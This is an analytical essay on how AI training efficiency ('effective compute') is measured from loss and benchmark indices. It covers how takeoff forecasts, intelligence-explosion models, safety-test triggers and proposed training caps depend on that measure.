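| Probability of the good answer, problem 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Probability of the good answer, problem 2 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Average loss on the good answers (nats) | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Average success rate with one attempt | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of a good answer in 1,000 attempts, problem 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
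| Chance of a good answer in 1,000 attempts, problem 2 | over 99.9% | 18% |

With 1,000 attempts per problem, model A produces good answers to both problems, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Model B will probably produce a good answer only to problem 1. Model B looks much better before post-training, but model A may end up better after it. Loss doesn't capture either difference, because it is the same for both models.

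Block also finds that next-token training improves coverage without directly targeting it, which helps explain why loss is a useful guide. The theory does not establish how often real models with equal loss differ in coverage, or by how much.

### A capability index

Benchmarks can score finished models, but most benchmarks are useful only for a few years. A test hard enough for new models gives old ones a score of zero, and new models get nearly everything right on an old test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its equation is

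$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function $\sigma$, which converts the difference between capability and difficulty into a score, is the link function.

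For example, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the equation predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

The researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on benchmarks from both sets. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method, with different units, to data that Epoch AI keeps updating.

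The index predicts a measure outside its own data fairly well: the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR estimates for each model. This is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. A straight-line fit from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon gave an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

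### From index scores to yearly efficiency gains

To estimate efficiency gains, *Rosetta Stone* uses the straight line mentioned earlier, $C_m = k \ln F + b$, where $F$ is training compute and better methods raise only $b$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate $k$ from families of models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. Three families had enough data, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average $k$ was 0.168.
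2. Use this $k$ to calculate $b$ for every other model, and measure how fast $b$ rises among the most capable models of each period. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that rise into compute. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$, a model needs $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less compute to reach the same capability.

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1 to 50, including their confidence intervals.

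| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Rise in $b$ per year | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

The estimate is so sensitive because $k$ enters the calculation twice. With a smaller $k$, compute explains less of the improvement between models and better methods explain more, which raises $\Delta b$. The last step then divides this larger $\Delta b$ by the smaller $k$. *Rosetta Stone* questions the LLaMA 3.1 result but gives no strong reason to exclude it.

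The same uncertainty affects comparisons between individual models. At the average $k$, the gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about 520 times as much compute. Using the $k$ from LLaMA 2 gives about 190 times, and using the $k$ from LLaMA 3.1 gives about 6,300 times.

The estimated gain also depends on how the frontier is defined. When the researchers followed the models with the highest $b$ at each date instead of the most capable ones, the gain rose from sixfold to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Including the distilled models they had identified and removed lowered the central estimate only from 6 to about 5.

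### Index-based and loss-based rates compared

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a higher estimate in 2025 using a different benchmark index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each of several score levels, he tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach it, and fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted mean gave nearly 60-fold. After also considering other evidence, he judged the overall rate to be 20-fold per year.

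| Source | Performance measure | Yearly efficiency gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, most capable models | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 (range across model families) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, models with the best methods | Index of 38 benchmarks | 9 | 3 to 40 (range across model families) |
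| Scher, calculated from scores | Artificial Analysis index | 16 (median), about 60 (weighted mean) | Single score levels range from 1.2 to 19,400 |
| Scher, overall judgement | Several kinds of evidence | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's judgement | Several kinds of evidence, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The central estimates based on benchmarks are all higher than the one based on loss, but their intervals overlap a great deal. The interval for the sixfold estimate extends down to 1, which would mean no progress.

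Scher's result is also less stable than his median suggests. Most of his lines are fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change a slope a lot. A critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models trained with exceptionally large amounts of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Both agreed that the threefold figure is too low for reproducing existing capabilities, but the critic still considered the method unreliable because the slopes varied so much.

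### Other differences between the estimates

Post-training probably explains part of the gap between the loss-based and benchmark-based estimates, since the benchmark scores include its effects and the losses don't. But the estimates also differ in period, models, compute data and statistical method, and each of these could produce a gap this large, so the gap doesn't establish that loss misses half or more of the progress.

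The index can be used to estimate how much the choice of years affects the measured efficiency gain. *Rosetta Stone* found that the most capable models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, and that the overall trend was 0.55. Better methods account for about 0.30 of the 0.55, which leaves 0.25 for growth in compute. If compute contributed 0.25 throughout, the efficiency gain was 1.8-fold a year before the break and about 13-fold a year after it. This calculation is rough, partly because the 0.30 comes only from models with known compute. Even so, the choice of years alone could matter more than the choice between loss and an index. Ho and colleagues' data stop in 2023, before the faster period began.

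Ho and colleagues also drew many of their models, including small ones, from research papers, while the other two analyses focus on the most capable or most efficient models. Developers of many commercial models don't disclose their training compute, so those models are missing from the benchmark-based estimates. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute. Including it would have made his line for that level less steep.

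Estimates for finished models have a further problem, because little is public about how much compute post-training takes. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but researchers count only the pretraining, the multiplier comes out twice as high as it should. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, and none of these estimates includes it. Some of the gains shown in the table as better methods may therefore come from uncounted compute.

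Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons that don't affect loss on old text collections. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Both would make benchmark-based estimates too high, while the loss-based estimate is too low for finished models because it leaves out post-training.

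To isolate the effect of the performance measure, researchers would need to calculate the rate from both loss and benchmark scores, using the same models and statistical method. None of these studies did this. The Epoch AI post comes closest, with a comparison of individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. That is close to the loss-based rate, although it comes from a benchmark and includes post-training.

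### One number for many abilities

An index is a more direct measure than loss of how well a model does tasks that people care about, but it still assumes that a single number can describe a model. *Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that this assumption is false and adopts it for simplicity. Its prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to do worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better on GeoBench.

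These exceptions are fairly small. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index predicts scores with an average $R^2$ of 0.81. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data without assuming a single dimension and found that two components explained most of the variation. The larger roughly matched the index. He named the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

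*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from about 100 public models. A few components captured much of the variation in benchmark scores, and within a family of models these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed only in how efficiently they converted compute into these capabilities. Ruan could also use simpler benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions.

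This is close to what effective compute requires. If training methods differ only in efficiency, and one component dominates, a single multiplier describes most of the difference between them. With two important components, a method could have a multiplier of 10 for one and 2 for the other, and the overall figure would depend on how many benchmarks measured each. *Rosetta Stone* gives the example of splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, which doubles its weight in the fit even though the models are the same. Estimates based on loss depend in the same way on the mixture of validation text.

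Strong correlations between benchmarks may also reflect how alike current models are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that an IQ score works for people because human brains are similar, and that a capability index works for language models because they are similar too. A single dimension would fit much less well if people took AI benchmarks or language models took IQ tests. The same problem could arise within AI if a new training method produced models with a very different mix of strengths.

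### What a unit of the index means

Lewis's main subject is the vertical axis of graphs of AI progress. Statements such as "progress is accelerating" require an interval scale, and he argues that no existing measure of AI capability provides one.

In the index, the size of a unit depends on the link function. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the same benchmark. The logistic function in the equation above makes these equal steps of one unit each. A linear link function, with the same slope as the logistic one at 50%, gives shrinking steps:

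| Score | Capability above the benchmark's difficulty, logistic link | Capability above the benchmark's difficulty, linear link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.8 |

The same scores show steady progress in one column and slowing progress in the other. The benchmark data give little basis for choosing between them. Lewis reports that *Rosetta Stone* compared a logistic link with a linear one cut off at the top and bottom, and found $R^2$ values of 0.8641 and 0.8683, respectively.

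He regards this as a fairly minor problem in practice. Models' index values correlate at about 0.97 with their simple ranks, so graphs of the general trend look much the same whichever link researchers choose. He worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. New tests tend to separate the best current models. If newer benchmarks separate similar models more sharply than older ones do, the index may not fully correct for this, and steady progress could look like acceleration.

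Lewis suggests that this may explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models and many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared that year. In the index data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the slopes would look the same if the new benchmarks really were sharper and the index had corrected for it properly.

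Users' impressions of the size of some steps also differ from the index. *Rosetta Stone* puts the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many users found the earlier improvement more impressive. The paper suggests that sparse data on older models may explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later improvement less noticeable. Lewis replies that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match users' impressions.

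How much this affects a compute multiplier depends on the calculation. Scher compared models at the same score level, so stretching or squeezing the scale would affect his result only through the width of the levels. *Rosetta Stone* relies on the distances between scores being meaningful. It measures $k$ on LLaMA models, most of them well below the 2025 frontier, and applies it to frontier models. If a different link function stretched only the top of the scale, frontier models might gain 20% more units a year while $k$ stayed the same. The efficiency gain would then rise from 6-fold to about 11-fold a year, using the rough division between methods and compute above.

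Moving from loss to a benchmark index gave researchers a measure that covers finished models, but some of their estimates now depend on the distances between models' scores as well as the order of the models. A multiplier calculated from loss curves for two methods doesn't have this weakness.

### Loss as reaction time, and replies to Lewis

Loss has a different problem, which Lewis explains by comparing it with reaction time. Psychologists measure reaction time on a scale with a true zero, so one person can be twice as fast as another, but that doesn't make the faster person twice as intelligent. Loss also has precise units and some relation to capability, but precise units don't make that relation linear.

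He also doesn't think effective compute solves the problem. He grants that it allows proper ratios between the efficiencies of different methods, but a tenfold gain in efficiency doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue the least bad summary of AI progress, because they are closest to what people care about. Revenue has meaningful units, but its trends aren't necessarily safe to extrapolate. A commenter who also liked revenue as a measure pointed out that extending Anthropic's current trend would make its revenue equal to the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

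The same commenter said that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. Another objected that even temperature, Lewis's example of a successful scale, is less simple than it looks. Thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where people calibrate them to agree, and for some purposes a logarithmic scale might be more natural than kelvins. This commenter thought engineers manage without a perfect scale by predicting specific outcomes from what they can measure and repeatedly checking those predictions. Lewis also recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones where possible.

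*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking particular milestones and comparing models' outputs side by side instead of reducing everything to one number. For compute multipliers, this would mean choosing an ability, such as repairing a certain kind of software fault, and estimating how much compute, including post-training, each method needs to reach it. Each ability would have its own multiplier, and many would be undefined until the older method reached the milestone.

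## How takeoff models and safety policies use the number

Forecasters and AI companies have mostly relied on a single number, effective compute. Forecasters use it to estimate takeoff speed, or how long AI would take to go from automating a modest share of human work to automating nearly all of it. Companies have used it to decide when a new model needs safety tests. Both uses require a way to estimate a model's abilities from its effective compute, and pretraining loss doesn't provide one.

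### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he acknowledged that nobody can currently measure the share of tasks AI could automate in a straightforward way.

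His model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

"Software" is the compute multiplier relative to the methods of 2020. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add.

In most measurements of particular fields, software efficiency doubled every one to two years. Hernandez and Brown, for example, found a doubling time of 16 months for image classification. Davidson assumed a longer doubling time of 2.5 years, or 1.3-fold growth a year, for methods that could train artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He took this assumption from Ajeya Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report and calls it conservative. Epoch AI explains that Cotra and Davidson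 lowered their rates partly because methods may improve fastest on whatever is easiest to measure.

The model then converts effective compute into automated work. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks after a training run equivalent to $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2020 methods, and all tasks after one equivalent to $10^{36}$. His evidence for this 10,000-fold gap is indirect. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. He also got a gap of about 100-fold by extrapolating from people, among whom a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. He considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

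None of this evidence involves loss. If forecasters replace Davidson's rate with a loss-based one, such as the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, they combine a rate measured on Wikipedia and newspaper text with a threshold defined by tasks in the economy. This is valid only if a method that halves the compute needed to predict text also halves the compute needed to automate bookkeeping or legal research.

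The choice of rate matters a great deal. Ignoring any help from AI itself, Davidson estimated that crossing the gap would take about 8 years. Developers could cover one factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, and the other three at about 0.4 factors of ten a year. In that estimate he had software growing a little faster than before, because he expected investment to rise. Changing only the software rate gives:

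| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Davidson) | 7.5 |
| 2.7-fold (loss) | 4.3 |
| 10-fold (newsletter author's judgement) | 2.4 |

The full model includes AI's own contribution to research, which shortens takeoff to about 5 years with Davidson's best-guess inputs. The median of his 10,000 simulations was about 3 years. In his sensitivity analysis, the two most important inputs were the compute needed for AGI and the size of the gap. How effective compute converts into tasks, for which he had the weakest evidence, therefore matters more than the returns to software research, which came fourth.

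### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets its threshold by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the point at which AI could replace the entire coding staff of an AI company, then working out how much effective compute that would take. The time horizon required for this is a guess. Beyond that point, effective compute determines the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. To estimate how fast research taste improves, the project used how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

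Notes by one of the forecasters show how a loss-based rate can enter such a model. Lifland (2025) collected evidence for an update of AI 2027, the group's earlier forecast, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. He started with Ho and colleagues' rate, which he gives as 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year. Other comparisons gave roughly similar rates for general exam questions but over tenfold a year for mathematics and coding. He settled on about fourfold a year, giving only a little weight to mathematics and coding, although the forecast was mainly about coding.

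Lifland then raised the rate because some methods gain more at larger scale. His 33% adjustment applies to the logarithm of the rate, so the result is $4^{4/3}$, or about 6.3-fold a year. He was highly uncertain about the size of the adjustment. With physical compute growing 4.5-fold a year, software would account for 55% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

An error in the software rate matters less here than in Davidson's model, because it also affects the threshold. Suppose that time horizons double every six months and AI needs ten more doublings to automate coding. If all trends continue, those doublings take five years whatever the software rate is. With a higher rate, effective compute grows faster, but each doubling of the time horizon also requires more of it, and the two effects cancel.

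They stop cancelling when growth in physical compute changes. Lifland expects it to slow to 1.55-fold a year by 2031. If it slowed to that rate immediately, the result would be:

| Yearly software gain | Effective compute required, relative to today | Years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Years if it grows 1.55-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $4.5 \times 10^5$ | 5 | 8.5 |
| 10-fold | $1.8 \times 10^8$ | 5 | 6.9 |

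The higher software rate shortens the forecast after a slowdown because it attributes less of past progress to physical compute.

This calculation assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same number of doublings. The project's authors prefer a curve on which later doublings take less effective compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, found that removing this assumption pushed his forecast for automated coding back five years, to 2034, with his other inputs unchanged. In the example, using a 10-fold software rate instead of a 3-fold one changes the result by less than two years.

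### Returns to research

The software rate has its largest effect on whether AI research could keep accelerating once AI does it. In a "software intelligence explosion", better AI improves training methods, which produce still better AI, without any additional computer chips. The usual model has efficiency $S$ grow as a power of all the research effort $R$ spent so far:

$$S \propto R^{\,r}$$

Doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. If research input has grown by a steady factor each year, cumulative effort has grown by the same factor, so

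$$r = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly efficiency factor})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of research input})}$$

Suppose input grows fourfold a year. If efficiency grows threefold, $r = \ln 3 / \ln 4 = 0.79$. If it grows tenfold, $r = 1.66$.

These values are on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it does each month. Each doubling of efficiency also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last. If $r$ is 1.66, that factor is 1.52, so each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. If $r$ is 0.79, the factor is 2.4, and each doubling takes 20% longer. With a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold gain would take just under two years in the first case and about 13 years in the second.

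Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that $r$ lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress would accelerate with a probability of about 60%. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly finds that efficiency is likely growing faster than research effort. According to Epoch AI, estimates of this kind have used Ho and colleagues' threefold rate, and raising it to tenfold would increase $r$ "several-fold". In the formula above, $r$ would increase only 2.1-fold ($\ln 10 / \ln 3$), whatever the growth in input.

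Uncertainty about research input matters as much as uncertainty about efficiency. The fourfold growth in input used here is only an illustration. Lifland roughly guesses that the number of researchers at leading AI companies, adjusted for quality, has grown by 50% a year. If only researchers count as input, even threefold annual efficiency growth gives $r = 2.7$. But researchers also need compute for experiments, and if that compute has grown faster than the number of researchers, including it lowers $r$.

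A loss-based multiplier may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for this loop, which depends on how much more research the AI gets done, not on how little compute developers need to reach a given loss. A method that improves the prediction of names and dates might raise the multiplier without producing better experiments. The AI Futures Project objects that Forethought's analysis converts all gains into numbers of parallel workers, which it considers an unnatural unit. The project models research taste instead. With its median inputs, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of its simulations, successive doublings get faster.

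### Why scale dependence pushes the other way

During a software intelligence explosion, physical compute stays fixed, but past efficiency gains came while compute was growing quickly. Some efficiency multipliers grow with scale, so part of those gains came from larger training runs. Crediting that part to research makes the estimate of $r$ too high.

Forethought shows how large the correction could be, using an extrapolation of Gundlach and colleagues' curves to 2025. Efficiency improves 21,400-fold in total if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Holding compute fixed raises the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. With research input growing fourfold a year, it also lowers $r$ from 0.86 to 0.46.

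If the same correction applied to a tenfold yearly gain, $r$ would fall from 1.66 to 0.89, just below the threshold. The correction may not apply, because the tenfold figure includes better data and post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might get around the limit by improving data, for instance by building better environments for reinforcement learning.

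Because Lifland expected compute to keep growing, scale dependence led him to raise his estimate of the rate of software progress. The same evidence is a reason to lower that rate when forecasting an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

However, Forethought also argues that an explosion would be more likely if new methods become useful only above certain scales. Past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find after a large increase in compute. If an explosion started when developers could already train with $10^{32}$ FLOP, researchers might find many improvements that don't work at $10^{27}$ FLOP, but nobody can estimate how many such improvements exist.

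In the Epoch AI post, Anson Ho says he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before examining the evidence. He still gives about a 15% chance to efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year after AI automates the research. His judgement seems reasonable, but it depends mainly on how strong he expects the compute bottleneck to be, and the experiments used as evidence for that bottleneck involved very small models.

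### What tenfold effective compute buys

Even a correct forecast of effective compute doesn't specify what the AI will be able to do. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* proposes a conversion for AI that already matches top human professionals. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would triple the number of copies of the AI, make them run 1.25 times as fast, and improve their quality by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured among the people in a profession. The post presents its analysis as speculative, with "huge error bars" on the last figure.

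Most of the evidence for that figure comes from exams and contests. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and the post converts both models' exam percentiles into standard deviations:

| Exam | Improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
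| AP calculus | 1.9 |

The average is 1.2, but the gain on AP calculus is almost four times the gain on the SAT. The post also compares three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. On both Codeforces, a programming contest site, and AIME, a mathematics contest, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and the post assumes a similar increase from o1-preview to o1.

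These comparisons don't use a consistent unit. The figure for GPT-4 mostly reflects pretraining compute, which the post infers partly from the models' prices, while the figures for the reasoning models refer to reinforcement learning. Neither comparison matches models on loss. A forecaster who multiplied a loss-based growth rate by 1.2 standard deviations would therefore have to assume that a factor of ten means the same thing in all three cases.

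Other evidence in the post gives different numbers. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Redwood Research puts more weight on the evidence from language models because it expects automated research to continue their trend.

The conversion rate matters because the post's median forecast is a millionfold increase in effective compute during the first year after AI automates AI research. At 1.2 standard deviations per factor of ten, quality would rise by 7.2 standard deviations, taking AI from just below the best people in a profession to about 6 standard deviations above them. At 0.8, the low end of the range implied by the GPT-4 comparison, it would rise by only 4.8. Both results require extending a scale based on differences between people far beyond any person's ability, and assuming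 that ability follows a normal distribution there.

The post's alternative method measures progress by the gap between a company's median employee and its best researchers, rather than by effective compute. If AI took two years to cross that gap, five more years of progress at the same rate would take it across two and a half more gaps of the same size. Forecasters could check the two-year figure against observed performance, but only once AI had nearly automated the research.

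All of these conversions also depend on the baseline. Davidson has raised the possibility of a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A tenfold efficiency gain within that paradigm is about 3.3 doublings, so it would be worth about $10^{10}$ times as much compute with today's methods. For this same improvement, a rule such as "1.2 standard deviations per factor of ten" would give 1.2 standard deviations with the new paradigm as the baseline and 12 with today's methods, so anyone using the rule in the new paradigm would have to measure the rate again.

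### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Safety policies have used effective compute more modestly, as a rule for when to repeat tests for dangerous abilities. Companies need such a rule because the tests take time and skilled staff. Larsen quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring them whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". A reply below his post says Google DeepMind's policy also referred to effective compute. Companies revise these policies, so their use of the term may have changed since he wrote.

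Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. In practice, Anthropic tracked how a model's capabilities scaled, and gave cross-entropy loss on test text as an example measure. Loss fits the definition poorly, because the definition counts better fine-tuning, whose benefits loss can miss. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also estimated in its policy that post-training progress was threefold a year, but called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

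Larsen objects that Anthropic's definition of effective compute doesn't specify the baseline methods, the scale of the comparison, or how to treat post-training that improves abilities without improving loss. He says OpenAI didn't define the term. He expects these problems to grow as AI moves away from pretrained language models, for example towards systems that reason better but recall fewer facts.

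Even the compute multiplier for an ordinary pretraining run can be ambiguous. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Multiplying its physical compute by the multiplier for its training methods counts the extra training in full. Estimating how much compute an efficient run would have needed to reach the same loss gives a smaller figure. A model could therefore pass a threshold under the first method but not the second. Anthropic once said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its earlier Opus model but had not reached the threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute. Outsiders can't check such a claim unless they know which method the developer used.

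Larsen proposes using benchmark scores directly. A company could run its thorough safety tests after every 5-point gain on a cheap, simple test such as MMLU. He acknowledges that companies can game benchmarks but points out that they can game effective compute too. A developer could let a model do badly on the chosen measure and then claim that effective compute had not grown.

A commenter suggested using physical compute instead, which is easier to verify and which a US executive order on AI already used. The reply was that a large improvement in methods can make two models with the same physical compute differ greatly in ability, so a physical compute threshold would become a worse measure of risk over time.

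There is still a good case for using effective compute as a simple, early trigger for safety tests. The trigger only has to go off before dangerous abilities appear, because the tests measure the abilities themselves, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary round of tests. Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining and can often predict it before the run starts. Loss also keeps falling while scores on hard benchmarks are still at chance, when Larsen's 5-point rule would give no signal.

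The size of the interval between tests matters if an ability has a threshold. On the invented exam, method A scores 25%, which is chance, until its loss falls to 2.4. The model is still at chance at $10^{23}$ FLOP, but it scores 33% with twice that compute and 45% with four times. A company that tested at $10^{23}$ FLOP and waited for a fourfold increase would miss the first half of the rise. The reply to the commenter also warns that dangerous abilities could appear in real models within a fourfold increase.

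A loss-based trigger also requires precise measurement. On method A's curve at $10^{25}$ FLOP, doubling effective compute lowers loss by only 0.019 nats. Changing the mix of training text can easily raise or lower the loss on a given validation text by more than that, without a matching change in dangerous abilities.

The more serious weakness is that reinforcement learning can add abilities without triggering a test. If it raises the loss, measured effective compute falls. A company could address this by also testing after a fixed period, a set amount of post-training, or a jump on a simple benchmark. OpenAI's clause about algorithmic breakthroughs may have served a similar purpose, though somebody would still have had to recognise the breakthrough. Combined with such rules, loss would be a useful early warning, but a company shouldn't assume a model is safe because its loss hasn't triggered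 a test.

### Limits on the size of training runs

Effective compute also affects proposals to limit training runs by law. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would cap runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The proposal says that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Because this would weaken the cap over time, the proposal also calls for restrictions on research into better methods.

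At that rate, a run at the cap would be equivalent after five years to a run of $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today. The equivalent would be $10^{29}$ FLOP at tenfold a year, and about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the 13-month doubling time that Forethought calculates for fixed compute. Forethought concludes that if most progress depends on scale, a cap would hold up better than its supporters assume, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. A policy that let training runs grow while trying to hold back better methods would be harder to maintain, because larger runs make the advantages of those methods easier to notice.

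However, the slow rate comes from pretraining loss, and a developer under a cap would have a strong reason to turn to better data and post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes, but has found no conclusive evidence. If developers can make large gains from post-training without larger runs, a regulator who relied on the loss-based rate would overestimate how long the cap would last.
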